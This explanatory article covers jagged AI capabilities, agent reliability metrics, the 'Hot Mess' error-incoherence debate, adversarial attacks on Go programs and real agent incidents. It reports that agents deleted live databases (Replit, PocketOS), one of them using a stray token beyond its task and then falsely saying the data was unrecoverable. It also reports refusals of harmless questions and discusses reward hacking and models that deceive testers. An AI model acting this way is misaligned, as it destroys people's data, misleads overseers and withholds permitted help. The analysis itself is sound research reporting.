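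The researchers ran 18 models on every question six times, without tools. The top five models got 96–98% of questions right on a single try. The stricter main score measures how often a model would get all four questions in a set right four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, at 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try but only 63.0% on the strict score, and refusals of harmless questions account for 4.4 points of that loss.

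Some of these sets contain a performance precipice. In one set of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced 11 failures in 324 attempts. A developer who had tested any of those three would have had little reason to expect trouble with the fourth.

Models on the benchmark also tended to do worse where people did better. People were most accurate on questions about images (84%) and least accurate on math and symbol manipulation (76%), while the models were most accurate on math and symbols (98%) and least accurate on images (83%). Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This is consistent with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who compared questions within a task rather than across different tasks. A sum with more carries is harder for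 almost anyone, but that doesn't help a user predict whether a model that can do the sum can also count the mugs.

The correlation probably exaggerates the reversal. The question writers kept only questions that had stumped at least one model from spring 2026, which removed many tasks that people and models both find easy. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their questions aren't a fair sample of everyday use.

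About 73% of the wrong answers were perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow pointed. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses, so the shift Zhou and colleagues found, from declining to answer to giving plausible wrong answers, is still visible two years later. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. However, nobody labeled the correct answers for doubt, so users can't assume that doubt signals an error.

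The gaps are much larger on harder visual tests. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which include counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Both models date from before autumn 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several stronger ones.

### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that training data covers some tasks well and others hardly at all. In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. It had probably seen the earlier problems or close copies of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, argues more generally in *ARC-AGI-3*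 (2026) that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and a program can check their answers exactly. On this view, a model's strengths look jagged only because we can't see which tasks its developers trained it on.

Coverage may also partly explain the trouble with images, but the evidence is indirect. When Kelly and colleagues made Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on math and symbols but only 3.1 points on images. More reasoning can catch a slip in a calculation, but it can't do much if the model misread the picture. The misreading could be due to a lack of suitable training pictures or to the way the model encodes images, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

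Extra reasoning also helps unevenly within mathematics. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) used a decade of questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, with error rates for all the students who took it. More reasoning changed both which questions models solved and how many, and sometimes made the results worse.

A second cause is that models learn shortcuts. Mitchell describes a 2018 network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones. The shortcut works well on any test set collected the same way, but fails when a clinic uses a ruler in all of its photographs or in none of them.

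Language models make similar mistakes. In 8% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered a well-known version of the question and missed the detail that the writers had changed, or accepted a false premise. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on trick questions like the one in its title. The car wash is close, which suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. The researchers found almost no relation between how natural a question sounded and how hard it was (a correlation of −0.06), which suggests that odd wording doesn't explain the failures.

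Irrelevant details can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In a word problem from Apple researchers, which Mitchell quotes, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. This may be another shortcut. Nearly every number in a school word problem matters, so a model that uses every number it sees will usually be right.

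*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a graduate economics exam. The irrelevant detail hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy. Some of that is unavoidable, because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse on it. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their success, so asking a model whether a task is easy gives little protection.

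The last possible explanation is that developers train models for what they measure. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers wanted higher benchmark scores, and a model can raise its score by solving more hard questions while still missing some easy ones. Training with human feedback also tended to penalize answers that hedged, which would explain why models started giving plausible wrong answers to questions they would previously have avoided.

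A network can perform a task unevenly partly because it has learned an underlying skill unevenly. In a small controlled experiment in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), a network learned to predict a property of the next board in a series. A good prediction depended on both a sum computed from the current board and a setting carried over from earlier boards. In learning to predict, the network also learned to compute the sum, but unevenly, which explained part of the unevenness in its predictions. The task is artificial, but the same thing could plausibly happen in a large model that developers reward for correct final answers and never test on the small skills those answers depend on.

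Training for a benchmark can also make a model look more general than it is. The ARC Prize Foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, presented puzzles as grids of numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt didn't name the benchmark or mention colors, yet the model's reasoning used the color that ARC assigns to each number. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions that pass a check. This thoroughly corrects the model's weakness on that kind of puzzle but may not help with its other weaknesses.

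### Go programs that lose to amateurs

An AI system can be far better than any human at a task and still have gaps in its ability. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than the best professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat the second program.

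In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker's main trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program. The trick also worked on other leading Go programs, so it wasn't a bug in one piece of software.

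A shortage of examples is a likely cause here too. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, so it would not have learned to defend a ring of stones if it never tried to surround one. The obvious repair is to train it on such positions, and KataGo's developers had already added hand-made ones to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others. They trained one version through repeated rounds of attack and defense, and built another on a different kind of neural network.

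Some of the repairs stopped the original attack, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. The new attackers won 91% of games against the version with hand-made positions, 81% against the version with repeated rounds and 78% against the new network. Most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the ring. The defenders had learned to handle the examples they were shown without learning the general idea that rings can be captured. This should be easier to fix in Go than in most areas, since the rules are exact and a program can generate as many practice games as needed.

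### ARC-AGI-3

Other gaps have closed very quickly. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of simple video games on a colored grid. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then get through several levels that combine what they learned in earlier ones. People could solve every game, but the best AI models scored below 1%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* scored GPT-5.5 at 0.43% that spring. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

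| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores measure how few moves a system needs compared with a human baseline, not the share of games completed, so the popular contrast between people at 100% and AI below 1% mixes two measures. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The gap in March was therefore smaller than that contrast suggests, though still enormous.

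The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In July, OpenAI found that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. The model could see its recent moves, with short notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old moves raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers such settings fair if they are general-purpose and open to all users, but not if someone built them for the benchmark.

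GPT-6 Astra could work out the games, but on the standard setup it was worse at deciding which notes it would need later. At the lowest reasoning setting above none, it scored 98.0% on the adapted setup and 17.5% on the standard one. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should also be able to choose its notes well, and it now reports both scores. If a company's software discards the model's reasoning between steps, the company will get the weaker performance, and a benchmark result from the adapted setup won't show this.

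The setup doesn't explain most of the progress, though, because the best score on the standard setup alone rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months. Small models haven't kept up. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%, so a business that picks a cheaper model may still get one with the old gap in ability.

### Whether the gaps are closing

Mitchell argues that these failures come from how language models learn. Models learn by predicting text, while people learn by acting in the world, seeking out information and caring about what happens. Mitchell thinks this difference leaves models with an understanding of the world unlike ours, if they have one, and so with errors we can't foresee. The essay quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Mitchell adds that benchmarks hide the problem,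 because models can score well by memorizing answers and are rarely tested on reworded questions.

Mitchell's essay appeared in June 2026, before the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3, and much of its evidence comes from older systems. The ARC-AGI-3 result counts against the argument, because the official scores come from unpublished games that ARC Prize designed to be unlike existing ones. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it appeared to be a genuine advance, but noted that nobody knew how robust the ability was. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, which most work lacks.

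*Humanity's First Exam* gives the best evidence that easy failures are being trained away. GPT-6 Astra had a strict score of 83.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released 11 weeks later, had 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, in about ten weeks. All four models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so the way they chose the questions can't explain the improvement. People also make mistakes on easy tasks. Individuals working without tools answered the first question of each set correctly 90.8% of the time, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 97.8% over the whole exam.

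Failures on any fixed set of easy tasks are quickly becoming rarer, but new failures keep turning up. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) points out that even if developers fix a particular failure within months, it remains hard to predict what models will fail at next. How much this matters depends partly on whether someone is deliberately searching for failures. An ordinary user may go a long time without meeting one of the remaining gaps, while KataGo's opponents found one each time they searched.

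More examples of silly mistakes won't settle the question, because people who collect them record only the failures. It would help to know how many new easy questions a writer has to try before one stumps the latest model. If that number rose from 20 to 2,000 over a few model generations, Mitchell's examples would still be real, but users would have much less reason to worry about them.

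## Whether stronger models fail more consistently and predictably

A failure is easier to handle if it happens on the same kind of task every time. If an agent always gets refunds for group bookings wrong, an airline can give those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. If it gets one refund in 20 wrong, with no pattern to the errors, somebody has to check all of them.

Newer models are more predictable than older ones in some ways. They estimate their overall success rate better and break fewer rules. But many still pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and they are poor at identifying which of their own answers are wrong.

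### Measuring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers don't accept good average performance as proof that a system is safe. The dimensions are consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail, and they define safety narrowly as how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

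Their main measure of consistency starts with p, the share of runs in which the agent passes a given task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The score is 1 minus the variance divided by 0.25, which simplifies to:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that passes half its runs scores (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0. One that passes 80% scores 0.6² = 0.36, and one that passes every run scores 1. A score as low as 0.36 seems fair for an agent that fails one run in five, because a customer who is refused a refund that the same agent would have approved on four other days has good reason to complain.

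An agent that fails every run also scores 1, because the formula measures agreement between runs, not success. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. The first always passes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The second passes each task in 60% of its runs, so it scores 0.2² = 0.04. A manager could avoid the first agent's failures by not assigning it the tasks it always fails, but the second agent could fail on any task.

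To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. Calibration is how closely these ratings match the agent's actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether the agent reports more confidence on its successes than on its failures. An agent that gets 70% of tasks right and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which tasks to check.

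The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent that always reports 70% scores 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79. If it reported 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.97.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent handles customer service for an airline, and a program plays the customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

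Each agent attempted every task five times. When the model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. They also had GPT-4o write five versions of each task with typos and abbreviations, as if typed in a hurry. In other runs, they changed the format of dates and data fields, or gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The Princeton group's website, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

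The gains look small partly because of the scale. Across the 15 models, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the weakest model scores 0.92 for robustness, because that measure compares a model's performance only with its own performance under normal conditions. This leaves the overall score little room to rise. About three quarters of the gap between the most and least reliable models comes from predictability.

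Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs, a task can only score 1, 0.36 or 0.04, so we can use these averages to estimate how many tasks had mixed results. GPT-5.5's score of 0.71 means it passed some runs and failed others on 30% to 45% of tasks. For the best-scoring model, the share was still 14% to 20%. Consistency also depends on the kind of work. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has a broader consistency score, which also covers the agent's actions and use of resources, of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

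Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task. But smaller models also fail more tasks on every run, which raises their consistency score. This is why the weakest of the 15 models has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. The comparison therefore doesn't show that larger models are more erratic on tasks that both sizes can do.

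Rewording the task reduced accuracy more than faults or new formats did. Agents kept between 76% and 96% of their normal accuracy, depending on the model. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, where there are few valid actions. Several did much worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to a different web search.

Agents handle technical faults well but struggle with new wording, which the researchers find counterintuitive. One possible explanation is that the fault test was easy. In the procedure they describe, a call that hits a fault gets up to three retries, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, and their sample code makes these retries automatically. Only about one fault in ten would remain after all three, so the agent would see a failure on about 2% of its calls.

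Calibration improved clearly. Early models were often confident about tasks they had failed, while the confidence estimates of recent models, especially Claude models, are closer to their real success rates. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The tracker's Brier scores show how little the models' stated confidence adds. The most accurate model succeeded 80.0% of the time and scored 0.81. It would have scored 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence every time. By the same calculation, 12 of the 15 models would have scored higher by always reporting their own average success rate. A model doesn't have this average in advance, but a company that has tested the model does, and it would learn little more from the model's stated confidence.

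Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. GPT-4o judged the violations, so its mistakes may have affected the counts.

Two benchmarks, each run with one software setup, are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general, as the researchers acknowledge. Each of the 26 airline tasks counts for nearly 4% of the τ-bench score. Five runs per task are also few. An agent that passed every task half the time would score about 0.2 for consistency on average, not 0, because five runs often lean one way by chance. Some agents found copies of GAIA's answers online before the researchers blocked the sites they knew of. On the full set of airline tasks, agents looked more overconfident than they were because the answer key marked some correct results wrong. The study doesn't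 cover models released since May 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether those are more consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of real incidents, such as an agent deleting a company's database. This is plausible, but they matched the measures to the incidents afterwards and didn't test the systems involved.

### Two kinds of error

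The consistency score records only whether a run passes, so an agent that fails a task in five different ways scores the same as one that makes the same mistake five times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes themselves to learn whether very capable AI is more likely to cause harm by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

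They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how far its answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose two models recommend a dose four times, and the right dose is 10 milligrams:

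| | Answers (mg) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Both models are always 2 milligrams off, so they have the same error. Model A always recommends too much, while Model B recommends too much half the time and too little the other half.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula for probabilities, and two alternative versions gave similar results. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. Over many tests, incoherence is the chance that a new run would pass a test that the previous run failed. High incoherence on programming tasks is therefore partly good, because it means that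 trying again often works.

### Longer runs and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, which comes in several sizes. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, real software bugs to fix, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

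On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when the models wrote more reasoning or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared different runs on the same question. Errors were clearly more incoherent in the longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind, and their errors on easy questions were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy.

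In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers also cite a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, people and organizations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This result reflects people's opinions, so it adds little to the measurements.

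Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog summary, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also think researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. More training makes a model pursue a badly chosen goal more effectively, so this kind of bias doesn't shrink as models improve.

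### How far the conclusions hold

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, objects that the paper uses "incoherence" in a much narrower sense than ordinary English does. By the paper's measure, an almost perfect model with tiny variance and even less bias counts as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as coherent.

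This objection is right, and the formula for programming tasks strengthens it. Suppose a better model passes a test in 90% of runs, and its predecessor passed it in 10%. The error falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A reader who saw only the incoherence figures would think the model had become more erratic, when it had learned to do the task most of the time. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

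RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, incoherence stays the same or falls as models grow. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, replied that it rises in two of the three main comparisons, but those two are the survey and the experiment with small networks. The third, which used real language models, had mixed results. The evidence supports the weaker claim in the researchers' revised blog summary, that larger models don't reliably make more coherent errors.

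Another dispute is about models that deliberately deceive people. Sohl-Dickstein argues that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But if the model behaved well whenever it detected a test, the measurements would show nothing wrong, and if it sabotaged a random tenth of its tasks, most of its error would count as variance. The paper therefore gives little evidence about deception either way. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* similarly accepts the measurements but not the conclusions about governance drawn from them.

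The finding about longer runs is the strongest in the paper, but its cause is unclear. On many questions, a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, so the question itself could make longer runs end in more varied answers, even if the model got no worse as it went on. The researchers' experiments also suggest that length isn't the direct cause. When they told models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may be a sign that the model is already going wrong. Users can still treat it as a warning, but cutting the model off early probably won't fix the problem.

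*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another online post, argues that a single number hides failures that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, never look for information that would have shown the danger, or have all the information and still choose badly. The post proposes repeating an instruction just before the agent acts. If that prevents the failure, the agent had lost track of the instruction. The post also proposes giving the agent a way to ask for more information, and if that prevents the failure, the agent had failed to look for it.

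The distinctions are sensible, and the tests would be easy to run. The post predicts that lost instructions will explain most of the incoherence, but it reports no results. This explanation is plausible for long programming tasks, but it fits the multiple-choice questions less well, because incoherence also rose with longer reasoning there, even though the questions are short and contain few instructions to lose.

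### When repeating a run helps

Averaging repeated answers reduces variance but not bias, which is the main practical difference between the two for a user. If a user averages each model's doses over many runs, Model B's average approaches 10 milligrams while Model A's stays at 12. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question. When they averaged the answers in groups, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and bias didn't change.

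Voting works in a similar way when the answer is yes or no. Suppose an agent decides whether to approve refunds and has an 80% chance of getting each case right in any run. If the runs are independent, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. If the agent is instead always right on 80% of cases and always wrong on the rest, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single run. Voting lowers accuracy on cases the agent usually gets wrong. If the agent gets a case right in 40% of its runs, a vote of five is right 32% of the time. A company that uses voting therefore needs to know that the agent is usually right about each kind of case, and high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

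None of this helps once the agent has acted. If five runs each send a payment, five payments go out, and averaging the runs won't recover money sent to the wrong account. As Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent in the real world usually can't reset its surroundings and try again. Sometimes a company can have the agent draft several plans, compare them, and carry out only one, or let it practice on a copy of the company's database. These approaches cost more, and they don't work when the agent can find out what to do only by acting, as in a conversation with a customer.

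Small random risks add up when mistakes can't be undone. An agent with a one in 1,000 chance of an irreversible mistake at each action has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 actions. Random mistakes are also harder to find in testing. If an agent always deletes the wrong file on a certain task, the first trial will show it. If it does so in one run out of 100, it has a 95% chance of completing five trials without deleting the wrong file.

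## What makes one mistake worse than another

The harm a mistake does depends mostly on what the software has permission to do and whether anyone can stop or reverse the damage. Documented cases range from a misspelled report to a death, and in several, one change to the setup would have made the mistake harmless.

### Wrong words and wrong dates

The mildest cases don't involve AI. Some older spellcheckers had "co-operation" in their dictionaries but not "cooperation", and suggested "Cupertino", a city in California. Writers who accepted the suggestion without looking put the word into documents of the European Union, the United Nations and NATO. A 2003 NATO text described "the Cupertino with our Italian comrades" as very fruitful. The linguist Ben Zimmer collected this and other examples of the "Cupertino effect" for the blog *Language Log*. These mistakes were mild because the program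 could only suggest a word, the writer and an editor could both reject it, and most readers could guess what the writer meant even after publication.

Spreadsheets make a similar substitution automatically. By default, Microsoft Excel turned the gene names SEPT2 and MARCH1 into the dates 2 September and 1 March. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reported such errors in about a fifth of the 3,597 papers it checked that came with gene lists in Excel files. The harm is small, because a date in a column of genes looks odd and the scientists usually still have their original data. But a reader can't always repair the file, because the saved version contains only the date, with no record of the name. If another researcher merges the list with a database, those genes may drop out without warning. In 2020 the committee that names human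 genes renamed some of them, changing SEPT2 to SEPTIN2.

A wrong word can also cause an alarm. In Georgia in 2012, someone typed "gunna be at west hall today" and the phone changed the first word to "gunman". The message went to a wrong number, and the recipient told the police. The West Hall schools went into lockdown while officers investigated, the *Gainesville Times* reported. The phone had replaced one word, just as the spellcheckers did, but the message reached a stranger, who couldn't recognize the typing error as a friend would have. The lockdown was the only harm, and it was the right response to the message as it arrived, because a school can't wait to find out whether a threat is real.

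### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot that answers questions about voting can't cast or cancel a vote, so it causes harm only if someone believes a wrong answer. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website.

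The test counted wrong answers rather than lost votes, which are probably much rarer. A voter who hears the wrong closing time may check it with the election office, or arrive early enough that the error doesn't matter. If 100,000 people asked, 14% got a wrong answer, and one in 20 of those missed the chance to vote as a result, 700 votes would be lost.

The deadline makes these mistakes more serious than their content suggests. If a chatbot gives a voter the registration office's old address, the voter can still go to the new one after discovering the error a week before the election, but an hour after the office closes for the last time, correcting the chatbot can't give that person the vote back.

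### The Replit deletion

An agent with access to a database can do damage before anyone reads its output. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using Replit's AI agent to build an app for SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, and Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change.

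The warnings were text for the model to follow and didn't limit its access. At the time, Replit used the same database for development and live customers, so a command that would have been harmless on a practice copy erased real records. SaaStr hadn't realized the database was shared. The setup also didn't force the agent to wait for a person's approval.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes, and Dhaka Stream quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, describing a "one-click restore". SaaStr recovered its data but says the false answer nearly prevented the recovery. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, the loss would have been permanent.

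Within days, Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones and keep agents out of the live ones by default. It also planned a mode in which users could discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any. SaaStr still doubted that anyone could enforce a complete freeze on such a platform.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. An agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on servers run by the hosting company Railway. Press reports are unreliable on some details. For example, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) names Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, which is another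 company's product. The accounts from PocketOS and Railway are more reliable, but they also disagree in places.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the PocketOS founder's view about 30 hours after the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. It searched for a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. The agent sent one command to Railway's API, which programs use to give Railway instructions, and the volume was gone nine seconds later.

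Railway's API didn't require confirmation. Crane contacted the company's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

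Railway later recovered all the data, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data, so that one command erased both. According to Abdelwahab, the command made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. PocketOS couldn't reach those copies itself and had to wait for Railway. Mallett puts the recovery two days after the deletion, too late for the customers who came on Saturday.

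The two sides also disagree about Railway's tokens. Crane wrote that every token had full power, while Abdelwahab describes narrower ones that the setup process didn't make obvious. Either way, the token PocketOS had left in a file was much more powerful than the company knew.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane and much of the press treated this as a confession, but a language model writes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not describe what produced the action. The record of the command is therefore better evidence than the agent's account. Replit's agent was wrong about something much easier to check.

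### More deletions, and one disputed case

Other incidents ended differently because the copies of the data were different. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Another deletion was harder to undo than the one at PocketOS even though it removed less. In a help request on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted the contents of a database but left the volume in place asked for the kind of rescue that PocketOS got. The reply was that these were very different scenarios, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume.

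Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that the Swedish broadcaster TV4 had investigated a technical breakdown affecting its show *The Challenge Sverige* and found human error and no AI involvement. Five days earlier, in October 2026, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* had reported that AI wiped out a season of the show weeks before its premiere. According to that story, as summarized by Örn (2026) in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, the production company gave an agent access to the server that held the edited episodes, and the agent erased hundreds of days of work. TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. Its program director then said that no AI agent had "acted independently", but Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this didn't rule out AI altogether.

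The claim about an agent rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources, so this case shouldn't count as an AI failure without better evidence. It is still useful for comparison because the loss would have been the same whoever or whatever deleted the files. The backup had failed, so the editors had to start again, and TV4 postponed the premiere to 2027. The raw footage survived. If it had been stored only on the same server, the company would have had to film the season again.

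### The death in Tempe

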